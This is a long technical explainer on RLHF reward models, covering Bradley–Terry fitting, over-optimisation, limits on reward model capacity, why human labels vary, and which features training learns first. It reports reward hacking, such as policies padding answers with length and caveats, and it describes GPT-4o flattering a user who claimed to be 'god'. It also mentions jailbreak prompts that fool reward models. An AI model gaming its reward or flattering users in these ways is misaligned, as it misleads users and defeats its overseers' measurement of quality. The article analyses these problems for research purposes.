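# Which Human Preference Differences a Reward Model Should Capture, and Reward Over-Optimisation

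## How reward models are trained and what over-optimisation is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply or a well-told story, but most people can pick the better of two replies. Developers collect these choices and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people tend to prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The language model is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt.

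The method grew out of work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between short video clips. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied it to text in 2019, for continuing passages in a given style, and Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries in 2020. Later systems copied the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

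### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. They wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which gave them a starting policy. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine model-generated answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each made up of two answers and a label for the one the person preferred. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to these pairs, which came from about 33,000 prompts. They then trained the policy against the reward model on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

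Some pairs of responses are easy to judge. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Many pairs are harder, and the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

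A reward model therefore needs a rule that links scores to choices and leaves room for disagreement. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers response $y_a$ to response $y_b$ is then

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b))}}$$

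When two responses have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that people prefer either one. A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the labels that people actually gave become as probable as possible. For a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

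$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of a yes-or-no classifier. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly influence training most.

Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pairwise data can therefore identify only relative rewards; adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. This can mislead people who compare scores across datasets. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) scored three public preference datasets with a single reward model. The preferred responses in one dataset averaged −4.23, while the rejected responses in another averaged +12.08.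 This does not show that the second dataset is better, because the scores have no shared zero.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. The earlier layers convert the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the model's internal representation $\phi(x,y)$, which has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B, for example. The new layer takes a weighted sum of those entries. Developers generally train the whole network, and they make only one pass through the data because further passes tend to overfit. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, but they keep the Bradley–Terry assumption.

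### Two ways of optimising against the score

Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the top one. Larger n means more pressure on the score, and researchers measure that pressure by KL divergence, which captures how far a new distribution over responses has moved from the original. It is the average, over the new distribution's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

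$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing between two responses gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, choosing among 16 gives 1.8, and choosing among 1,000 gives 5.9. When the number of responses is already large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats and doubles the compute needed to produce an answer.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, for InstructGPT) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. After many rounds the policy can end up a long way from where it started, producing text unlike anything in the preference pairs. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. With $\pi_0$ for the starting policy and $\pi$ for the one in training, the objective is to maximise

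$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the starting policy. A response that the policy gives ten times as often as the starting policy did incurs a penalty of $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, which its score must be high enough to offset. The objective's exact solution reweights the starting policy's responses according to their scores.

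Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does for the same improvement. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods, though it is reasonable for comparing two runs of the same method.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

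This training raises the proxy reward, which is the score from the learned reward model, but developers want to improve how people judge the policy's outputs. Tracking human judgment throughout a training run would take an enormous number of labels, so researchers who study the gap use a stand-in called the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the gold model and had it label 100,000 pairs. They trained much smaller proxy models on 90% of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model, which the policies were never optimised against. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

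The design makes large experiments practical, but a gold model is itself a reward model with its own errors, and any error it shares with its proxies will go undetected.

Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising during training while the gold reward stalls or falls. Typically the gold reward rises at first, peaks and then declines. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, and the problem is what the proxy reward measures.

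Length is a clear example. In Arena Human Preference, a public dataset of votes between chatbot answers, Chang and colleagues found that the preferred responses averaged 1,055 tokens (word pieces) and the rejected ones 624. Some of this gap is justified, since fuller answers are often better. But a reward model trained on such pairs can rank many of them correctly by rewarding length alone, and a policy trained against that reward model will write longer answers. The extra words may be informative at first, but later they restate the question and add unnecessary caveats, and the proxy reward keeps rising after readers find the answers too long. For the RLHF stage, Chang and colleagues added an explicit penalty for over-long responses to their reward.

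Flattery can work the same way. After an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o validated a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert attributes this kind of behaviour to preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive.

Developers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. Ouyang and colleagues added it to InstructGPT to limit over-optimisation, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL with no measurable gain in gold reward, and its effect on the gold reward was much like that of stopping training early. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings, and it comes from one pairing of policy and reward model. It is still the more direct evidence, and it suggests that a KL penalty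 cannot make up for a reward model that scores the wrong things.

The risk of over-optimisation also helps explain how developers combine learned preference models with program-checked rewards in 2026 training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker replaces the reward model, and the policy earns its reward only if the answer matches a known solution or the code passes its tests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this as a way to prevent reward hacking in mathematics, code and checkable instructions, but not in tasks whose results are hard to verify. For those tasks, developers use preference-trained reward models or rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as explicit criteria for another language model to grade. Chang and colleagues order their eight training stages largely by how easily a policy can game the reward, with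 mathematics and coding early and RLHF last. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) likewise places RLHF after verifiable rewards and software engineering. Reward models are also changing in form. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before scoring them, and cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones. This model still learns from human preference data, and Nvidia collected more for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

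### Capacity

A reward model's capacity is the limit on how many distinctions between responses it can learn. Capacity depends on the model's size, its internal representation and the number of labelled comparisons.

Reward model size is the easiest factor to vary. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons, and optimising against the larger ones led to higher gold rewards. Two even smaller models performed barely better than chance.

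A reward model can only tell responses apart if its internal representation does. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two responses differ in one feature and the representation drops that feature. Both responses then have the same representation and must receive the same score. People prefer one of them two times in three, but the reward model has to predict an even split. Reweighting the final layer cannot fix this. If the dropped feature were a factual error, the reward model could not penalise that error, however many labels it was trained on.

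The number of labelled comparisons also limits a reward model's quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling for this. Suppose each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and the labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than choose the best response among those that appear in the comparisons, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Adding a limit $K$ on KL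 divergence, the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. If every response suits every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the label ceiling by only about 37%. Moving the policy further than the labels can support adds nothing to the ceiling, and against an imperfect proxy it invites over-optimisation.

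The independence assumption is strong, because a real reward model applies what it learns about one response to similar ones. But when Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons over that range, the best gold reward they could reach closely followed the predicted slow curve. They used labels from a gold model and selected among samples from a fixed policy, so they did not test human labels or full policy training.

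Because reward models improve this slowly with more labels, it matters which differences the labels capture. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusals but not subtle differences in truthfulness. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap in the open reward model they used, which has about 8 billion parameters. It could not reliably judge whether a response satisfied a complicated set of instructions, and they excluded such prompts from their RLHF stage.

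Two reward models can agree with people equally often and still miss different things. One might overlook small factual errors, while the other might miss a mild preference for warmer greetings. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If that held in general, only the overall error rate would matter. But they varied only size and the amount of data, and did not compare models that used the same capacity to learn different distinctions. It is still an open question which differences in human judgment a reward model of limited capacity should learn.

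## What varies in human judgments and what a single score can represent

Two people who compare the same pair of responses may choose differently, and one person may choose differently on different days. Whether a reward model should learn a difference depends on its cause, which a preference label does not record.

### Five reasons why labels vary

Much of the variation reflects shared judgments of quality. Almost everyone prefers a correct explanation to a muddled one, and people rely on a fairly small set of reasons. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorted those reasons into 21 categories, then asked people to explain their choices between pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots. People chose "other reasons" only 8.35% of the time.

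People who share these reasons can still weigh them differently. In the disagreements examined in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators often differed on answer length, formatting, whether the model should have refused, and personal taste. Agreement is even harder to reach on fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of stories and agreed with one another on the better one 51.9% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%. Two of the readers cared more than the rest about engagement and authenticity.

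Disagreement like this could also be noise, which can be tested by asking the same people again. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses data from about 2,000 people who answered the same 49 survey questions twice. After subtracting the average answer to each question, it attributes 61% of the remaining variance to stable differences between people and 39% to changes from one occasion to the next. These proportions may not carry over to judgments of AI answers. In a smaller test on AI answers, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. This is the rate expected if everyone picks their usual favourite four times in five. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called the answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

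Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference. One annotator rated the same stock greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. Annotators who contradicted themselves more rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving them out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this link may come from the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Nobody has yet shown that leaving such annotators out produces a better reward model.

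Two sources of variation remain. Raters have limited attention, so they may miss a factual error late in an answer that they would have objected to had they seen it. They also favour surface features, such as length, tidy formatting and a confident tone, more than these features improve the answer.

| Source of variation | Same person, asked again | Different people | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
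| Shared judgment of quality | Same choice | Same choice | Careful review that confirms the choice |
| Stable difference between people | Same choice | Different choices | Repeated labels with rater identities |
| Limited attention | Often a different choice | Often different choices | More time or help for the rater |
| Liking for surface features | Same choice | Often the same choice | Changing the surface and keeping the content |
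| Noise | Often a different choice | Often different choices | Repeated labels, which average it out |

Repeating labels distinguishes stable taste from noise. It does not distinguish good answers from those that only look good, because raters agree about both, or a rater's careless mistake from one caused by a flaw that is hard to see. Most preference datasets do not repeat labels.

### Embedding loss and agreement cost

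A single score might be unable to reproduce the pooled choices even if every label were careful and sincere. Dong and colleagues prove that any reward model's shortfall splits exactly into two parts.

Let $\bar p$ be the share of people who prefer one response to another. A model that knew every such share would still have some loss, because people disagree, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ stands for that minimum. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the same share after averaging over all the pairs that the internal representation $\phi$ cannot tell apart, and let $F(\Delta r)$ be the share that the reward model predicts from the gap between its two scores. Then

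$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\right]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, F(\Delta r))\right]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

KL divergence measures how far one win rate is from another, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and pairs. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises when no set of scores can reproduce the win rates that remain after the representation merges responses. The split is exact because the reward model must predict the same win rate for all the pairs that the representation merges, so only their average affects the fit.

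In the simplest case where a single score loses agreement with human judgments, three responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next two times in three. This can happen even if every reader is rational. Suppose one reader ranks a brief answer first, a thorough one second and a warm one third. Another ranks them thorough, warm, brief, and a third ranks them warm, brief, thorough. Two of the three readers then prefer brief to thorough, two prefer thorough to warm, and two prefer warm to brief. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

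Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins two comparisons in three must score log 2, or about 0.69, above its rival. To match the readers' choices, the brief answer would have to score 0.69 above the thorough one, the thorough one 0.69 above the warm one, and the warm one 0.69 above the brief one. These gaps add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but the gaps around the loop must sum to 0 because each score is added once and subtracted once. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on each pair, with an excess loss of 0.057 nats per pair.

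All of that loss is agreement cost, because the representation keeps the three responses apart. If the representation instead merges the brief and warm answers, the thorough answer wins half its comparisons against the merged pair, since it beats the warm one two times in three and the brief one only one time in three. Equal scores fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost is 0. The excess loss is still 0.057 nats per pair, but all of it is now embedding loss. In this example, the richer representation only moves the loss from embedding loss to agreement cost.

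Dong and colleagues show that as a representation becomes finer, the embedding loss falls, while the agreement cost they can guarantee rises because more cycles become visible. They measured both on ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi, and human votes on chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). They turned each item into a list of numbers with off-the-shelf sentence encoders and varied the size of the representation. As the size grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. For MT-Bench, the only one of the three datasets with chatbot answers, they say only that the total "may be" lowest at an intermediate size.

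This is weak evidence that a smaller representation is better. If a finer representation keeps every distinction in the coarser one, as the theory assumes, a reward model built on it can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as one built on the coarser representation. Its total loss therefore cannot be higher when both are fitted exactly to the same win rates. An increase in loss at large sizes must have another cause, such as a fitting procedure that stops too early or, in a real reward model, too few labels for each distinction. The firmer conclusion is that a richer representation brings less benefit when people's pooled preferences form cycles, because some of the loss it removes is offset by a higher agreement cost.

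Training the representation and the scores together does not reliably find a good balance either. Total excess loss rose over ten simulated rounds in which Dong and colleagues refitted the reward and then shifted the responses towards high-scoring ones.

### Differences that raters miss

The decomposition takes the pooled win rate as the thing to reproduce. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, asks whether the win rate reflects what people value in the first place. Xing's model gives the log-odds of choosing one response over another as

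$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

The true difference $\Delta^*$ is the gap in value that the rater would find after considering everything relevant. Attention, $\beta$, determines how much of that gap is reflected in the choice, and it varies from pair to pair. The default term $\eta$ captures effects of order, format or salience that do not scale with the true difference. The equation's form comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people stop gathering information when more of it is not worth the effort. Xing uses the theory to motivate the equation but does not derive it in full.

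Suppose two answers differ in value by 0.1 and the rater reads both closely, with $\beta = 1$. The log-odds are 0.1, so the better answer wins 52.5% of votes. Now suppose one answer contains a dangerous error that makes the true difference 2, but the error is so hard to spot that $\beta$ is 0.05. The log-odds and the vote share are the same as before. Xing calls the first pair *hard because close*, since the answers really are similar in value, and the second *hard because hidden*, since the rater misses a large difference. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives both pairs a score gap of 0.1, so a policy trained on it has almost no incentive to avoid the dangerous error.

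Collecting more labels is an inefficient remedy. Without a default term, finding out which answer is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least $3.24/(\beta\Delta^*)^2$ labels. For the hidden error, this minimum is more than 300, and raising attention tenfold would cut it to 4. Neither more labels nor a larger reward model would let a developer tell a hidden gap from a small one, because only the combined log-odds can be estimated from the labels.

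Uneven attention can put answers in the wrong order, whereas uniformly low attention would be fairly harmless because it would shrink every score gap by the same factor. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default term. One choice of scale gives the following numbers.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer |
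|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

A reward model can rank a worse answer above a better one even when the majority is right about every pair. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate. For example, if answer A wins 60% of its comparisons, and answer B loses to A but beats answer C so heavily that it averages 64%, the model ranks B above A. B has the higher average because C's faults are obvious next to B and hard to see next to A.

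Xing tested whether one score per chatbot could explain 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. If one score per chatbot explained the votes, the log-odds of each chatbot beating the next would sum to 0 around any loop (such as A against B, B against C, and C against A), apart from sampling noise. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. In votes simulated from those scores, the unexplained share averaged 2.5%, and it reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of the simulations.

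The misfit is statistically clear but small, at about 0.003 bits per vote before correcting for noise, and counting ties as half wins weakened the result. The votes pool many prompts and people, so the cycles could come from differences in taste as easily as from uneven attention. Averaging over prompts may also hide larger cycles among individual answers. The test is therefore evidence against a single score per chatbot, but it doesn't show why such a score fails.

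An experiment in which the researchers knew the true difference gives more direct evidence about attention. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer it was. Response time gave some indication of the size of the gap, as people took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest gaps. Xing therefore recommends that annotation platforms record response times. These could help identify pairs over which raters hesitated, but a rater who misses an error has no reason to slow down.

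### Pooling people who want different things

Uneven attention is one case of a wider problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or a passing mood. They prove that with unlimited data, and with every pair equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

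$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$. This is the average win rate that ranked B above A in Xing's example. It depends on how often people prefer a response, not how strongly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model scores that information low and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of value when the information is included, while every other user gains 10. Including it adds an average of 1.2 units per user, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out.

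Ranking responses by Borda count matches ranking them by average value when hidden context scatters people's judgments of every response in the same way, as ordinary carelessness might. Treating disagreement as noise is then correct, and the errors cancel out. The two rankings can differ when hidden context affects some responses much more than others. No method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Under the Borda count, raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences.

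Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of the jailbreak prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7% and the combined model on 25.1%. The harmlessness model was only 49.5% accurate at judging helpfulness, which is about chance, while the combined model was 68.2% accurate.

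Their remedy is to predict a spread of scores for each response. A wide spread indicates that something missing from the input affects people's judgment. The developer can optimise the low end of the spread, which penalises responses that some raters would strongly reject. In the best version, this cut the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13.4%, while helpfulness accuracy fell 2 points below that of the ordinary combined model. They tested only the reward models' choices and did not train a policy.

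The method has to infer disagreement from single labels. Disagreement is easier to detect in datasets with several labels per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains models on four such datasets to predict a mean and a spread, using the share of annotators who chose each response as the training target.

### A separate score for each person

Another approach is to stop pooling different people's preferences. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the more popular response disappoints 49% of people every time, while mixing the two in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time.

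When people split over which of two responses is better, the benefit of a person-specific model depends on why they split. If there are two groups with settled tastes, a model given each user's group can satisfy everyone. If each person wavers between the two responses, information about the user doesn't help. The pooled data look the same in both cases.

Barreto and colleagues give person $h$ the reward

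$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y) \cdot w_h$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features that the model learns from everyone's labels and $w_h$ contains that person's weights for them. Training requires an anonymous identifier for each rater. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes few labels.

They tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model and 60,829 comparisons. Simulated raters each liked or disliked 13 measurable features, such as length and the number of adverbs. With 10 labels from each of 500 new users, the personalised model predicted their other choices about 70% of the time. Refitting an ordinary reward model's last layer for each user did not improve it, which suggests that features learned without rater identities miss much of how people's preferences differ. In best-of-n sampling with 30 labels per user, the personalised model's picks beat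 the ordinary model's, and the gap widened as n grew towards 40.

These simulated raters were unusually easy to learn from because they made no errors, their preferences never changed, and those preferences had the weighted-sum form that the method assumes. A harder test used existing reward models in place of people, on comparisons where at least three of the models disagreed with the majority. With 50 labels for each new simulated person, the method matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases. Neither test used labels from individual people. If people repeat their own choices only 68% of the time, a model will learn less from 30 of a person's labels than from 30 of a simulated rater's.

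Person-specific models have other drawbacks. Barreto and colleagues' error bound does not fall to 0 with more labels per rater unless the number of raters also grows, so a fixed labelling budget is best spread over many people who each label a little. Too many features can turn the system into a separate reward model for each rater, with nothing shared to help with new users. If people mostly agree, a person-specific model will usually need more data than an ordinary one to reach the same accuracy.

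Choices also show little about how strongly a person prefers one response to another. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study models that adapt to a new person from a few example choices in their input. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they prove that learning from choices alone can leave an error for some people, even with unlimited examples. They also prove that adding response times removes this error under a standard model of decision-making. They tested a small language model, GPT-2, on data from 42 people choosing between gambles over snacks. Given 16 choices from someone outside its training data, it predicted their other choices correctly 63.1% of the time, and 70.5% when response times were included.

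### Who loses when disagreement counts as noise

When developers treat all labels as noisy measurements of a single preference, people with uncommon preferences lose out, especially on issues that matter more to them than to everyone else. Majority voting among annotators can under-represent whole demographic groups, not just scattered individuals, according to earlier research that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews.

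Policy training then widens the gap between majority and minority preferences. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the size of this effect for two responses that the starting policy gives equally often. The optimal policy's odds of giving one over the other equal the population's odds of preferring it, raised to the power $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is now the coefficient of the KL penalty. Typical values are between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer one response, the odds are 4 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ they become $4^{10}$, or about a million to 1. Even a 51–49 split becomes roughly 98–2 when $\beta$ is 0.01. So even if a reward model fits the minority's share accurately, training will almost eliminate the minority's choice from the policy's output.

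The usual reply is that a single policy must settle on something, and that the majority's choice is often right. Slocum and colleagues partly agree, because raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and much of that may be random error, which amplifying the majority would cancel out. Their method controls the diversity of outputs separately from the pull towards the starting policy, and can in theory match the population's proportions exactly. In practice it worked best somewhere between standard training and exact proportions. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the strongest preferences is also risky, because a small group with extreme views could then sway the result.

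The reply is convincing for noise, because if one rater in five made a mistake, nobody benefits from seeing the worse answer a fifth of the time. The reply is weaker for stable differences in taste, since a chatbot can often ask what the user wants or infer it from the conversation. It is even weaker for the Pell Grant example, where one extra sentence would serve the minority and take everyone else a few seconds to read. When an answer contains a hidden error, the majority's choice may be wrong.

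Developers need to know how much of the disagreement in their data is noise before they average the judgments. To estimate this, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having annotators repeat a small share of their comparisons, which costs far less than relabelling a whole dataset.

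## What the standard training loss teaches a reward model first

Even with perfectly clean labels, a reward model would not have the capacity to learn every preference difference. Developers rarely choose which ones it learns. The Bradley–Terry loss determines that, and it depends only on how well the model's scores predict people's choices.

### How one pair changes the weights

Take a pair of responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt. Let $z$ be 1 if the person chose $a$ and 0 if the person chose $b$, and let $\hat p$ be the reward model's predicted chance of $a$. If the score is a weighted sum of features, $r = w \cdot \phi$, the gradient of the loss on this pair is

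$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = (\hat p - z)\,\bigl(\phi(x,a) - \phi(x,b)\bigr)$$

Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. Because the gradient's first factor is the prediction minus the label, pairs that the model ranks wrongly influence training most. The second factor is the difference between the responses' features, so a pair has no effect on a feature's weight if both responses have the same amount of that feature.

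At the start of training the model predicts roughly an even split for every pair, so the first factor has a magnitude of about one half. Each weight then grows in proportion to how much more of its feature the chosen responses contain, on average, than the rejected ones. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* for direct preference optimisation with weighted-sum scores, which reduces to the same calculation. They also show that a feature with no bearing on quality usually still has some weight at the end of training. This can happen because chosen responses contain more of it, or because it is correlated with something people value. Training on more pairs from the same source does not remove the weight.

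But if people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model based on quality alone, and the reward model could measure quality exactly, length would end up with no weight given enough data, however closely it tracked quality. Length keeps its weight if raters favour it for its own sake, or if the reward model cannot represent the quality that usually comes with it. A reward model of limited capacity will always be unable to represent some qualities.

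### Length against a factual error

Suppose one response is noticeably longer than the other in 90% of pairs, and people choose the longer one 60% of the time. In 2% of pairs, only one response contains a factual error, and people choose the correct response 95% of the time.

A reward model that knows nothing predicts an even split and has a loss of log 2, or 0.693 nats, on every pair. If a feature differs in a fraction $f$ of pairs and predicts the choice correctly with probability $q$, learning it lowers the average loss by

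$$f\,\bigl[\log 2 + q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)\bigr]$$

| | Length | Factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ in it | 90% | 2% |
| Correct predictions on those pairs | 60% | 95% |
| Loss saved on each of those pairs | 0.020 nats | 0.495 nats |
| Loss saved per pair over the whole dataset | 0.018 nats | 0.010 nats |
| Size of the first gradient | 0.09 | 0.009 |

A model with room for one feature therefore learns length. A developer who chose between the models by accuracy on held-out pairs would also pick the length model, which ranks 59% of all pairs correctly, compared with 50.9% for the error model. The error would have to appear in about 3.7% of pairs before the loss favoured it. The loss doesn't account for how much harm an error does, so a wrong drug dose and a wrong publication date would get the same weight if they were equally common and put raters off equally.

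A model with enough capacity for both features learns both, but it learns length first. In this example, plain gradient descent takes about 90 times as many steps to bring the weight on the error feature to half its final value as it takes for length. Common optimisers rescale their steps, which can narrow the gap, and a real network does not keep each feature in its own weight. But with only one pass through the data, the model has few chances to learn a rare feature.

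Real preference data contain similar imbalances. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's representation into a few readable features, to describe how paired responses differ in seven datasets. In 45% of pairs from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, the responses differ in Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type, which changes the win rate by 19 points after controlling for length. In 16% of pairs, they differ in refusing the user's request, which changes the win rate by 31 points. If those gaps are centred on an even split, each feature is worth about 0.008 nats per pair by the formula above. In 9% of pairs, one response claims to be able to generate images and the other admits that it cannot. This changes the win rate by only 3 points, so it is worth about 0.00004 nats, or 200 times less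 than formatting.

These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choice. About four such features per pair gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement over chance achieved by a fine-tuned reward model with 3 billion parameters. So a few easily described differences can explain much of what a reward model predicts, at least for conversations without a single correct answer. The analysis left out mathematics and coding questions.

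### Reward gaps that barely depend on the prompt

The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so any feature of the prompt alone cancels out of the gradient. The prompt can affect training only through features that combine it with a response, such as whether the response answers the question.

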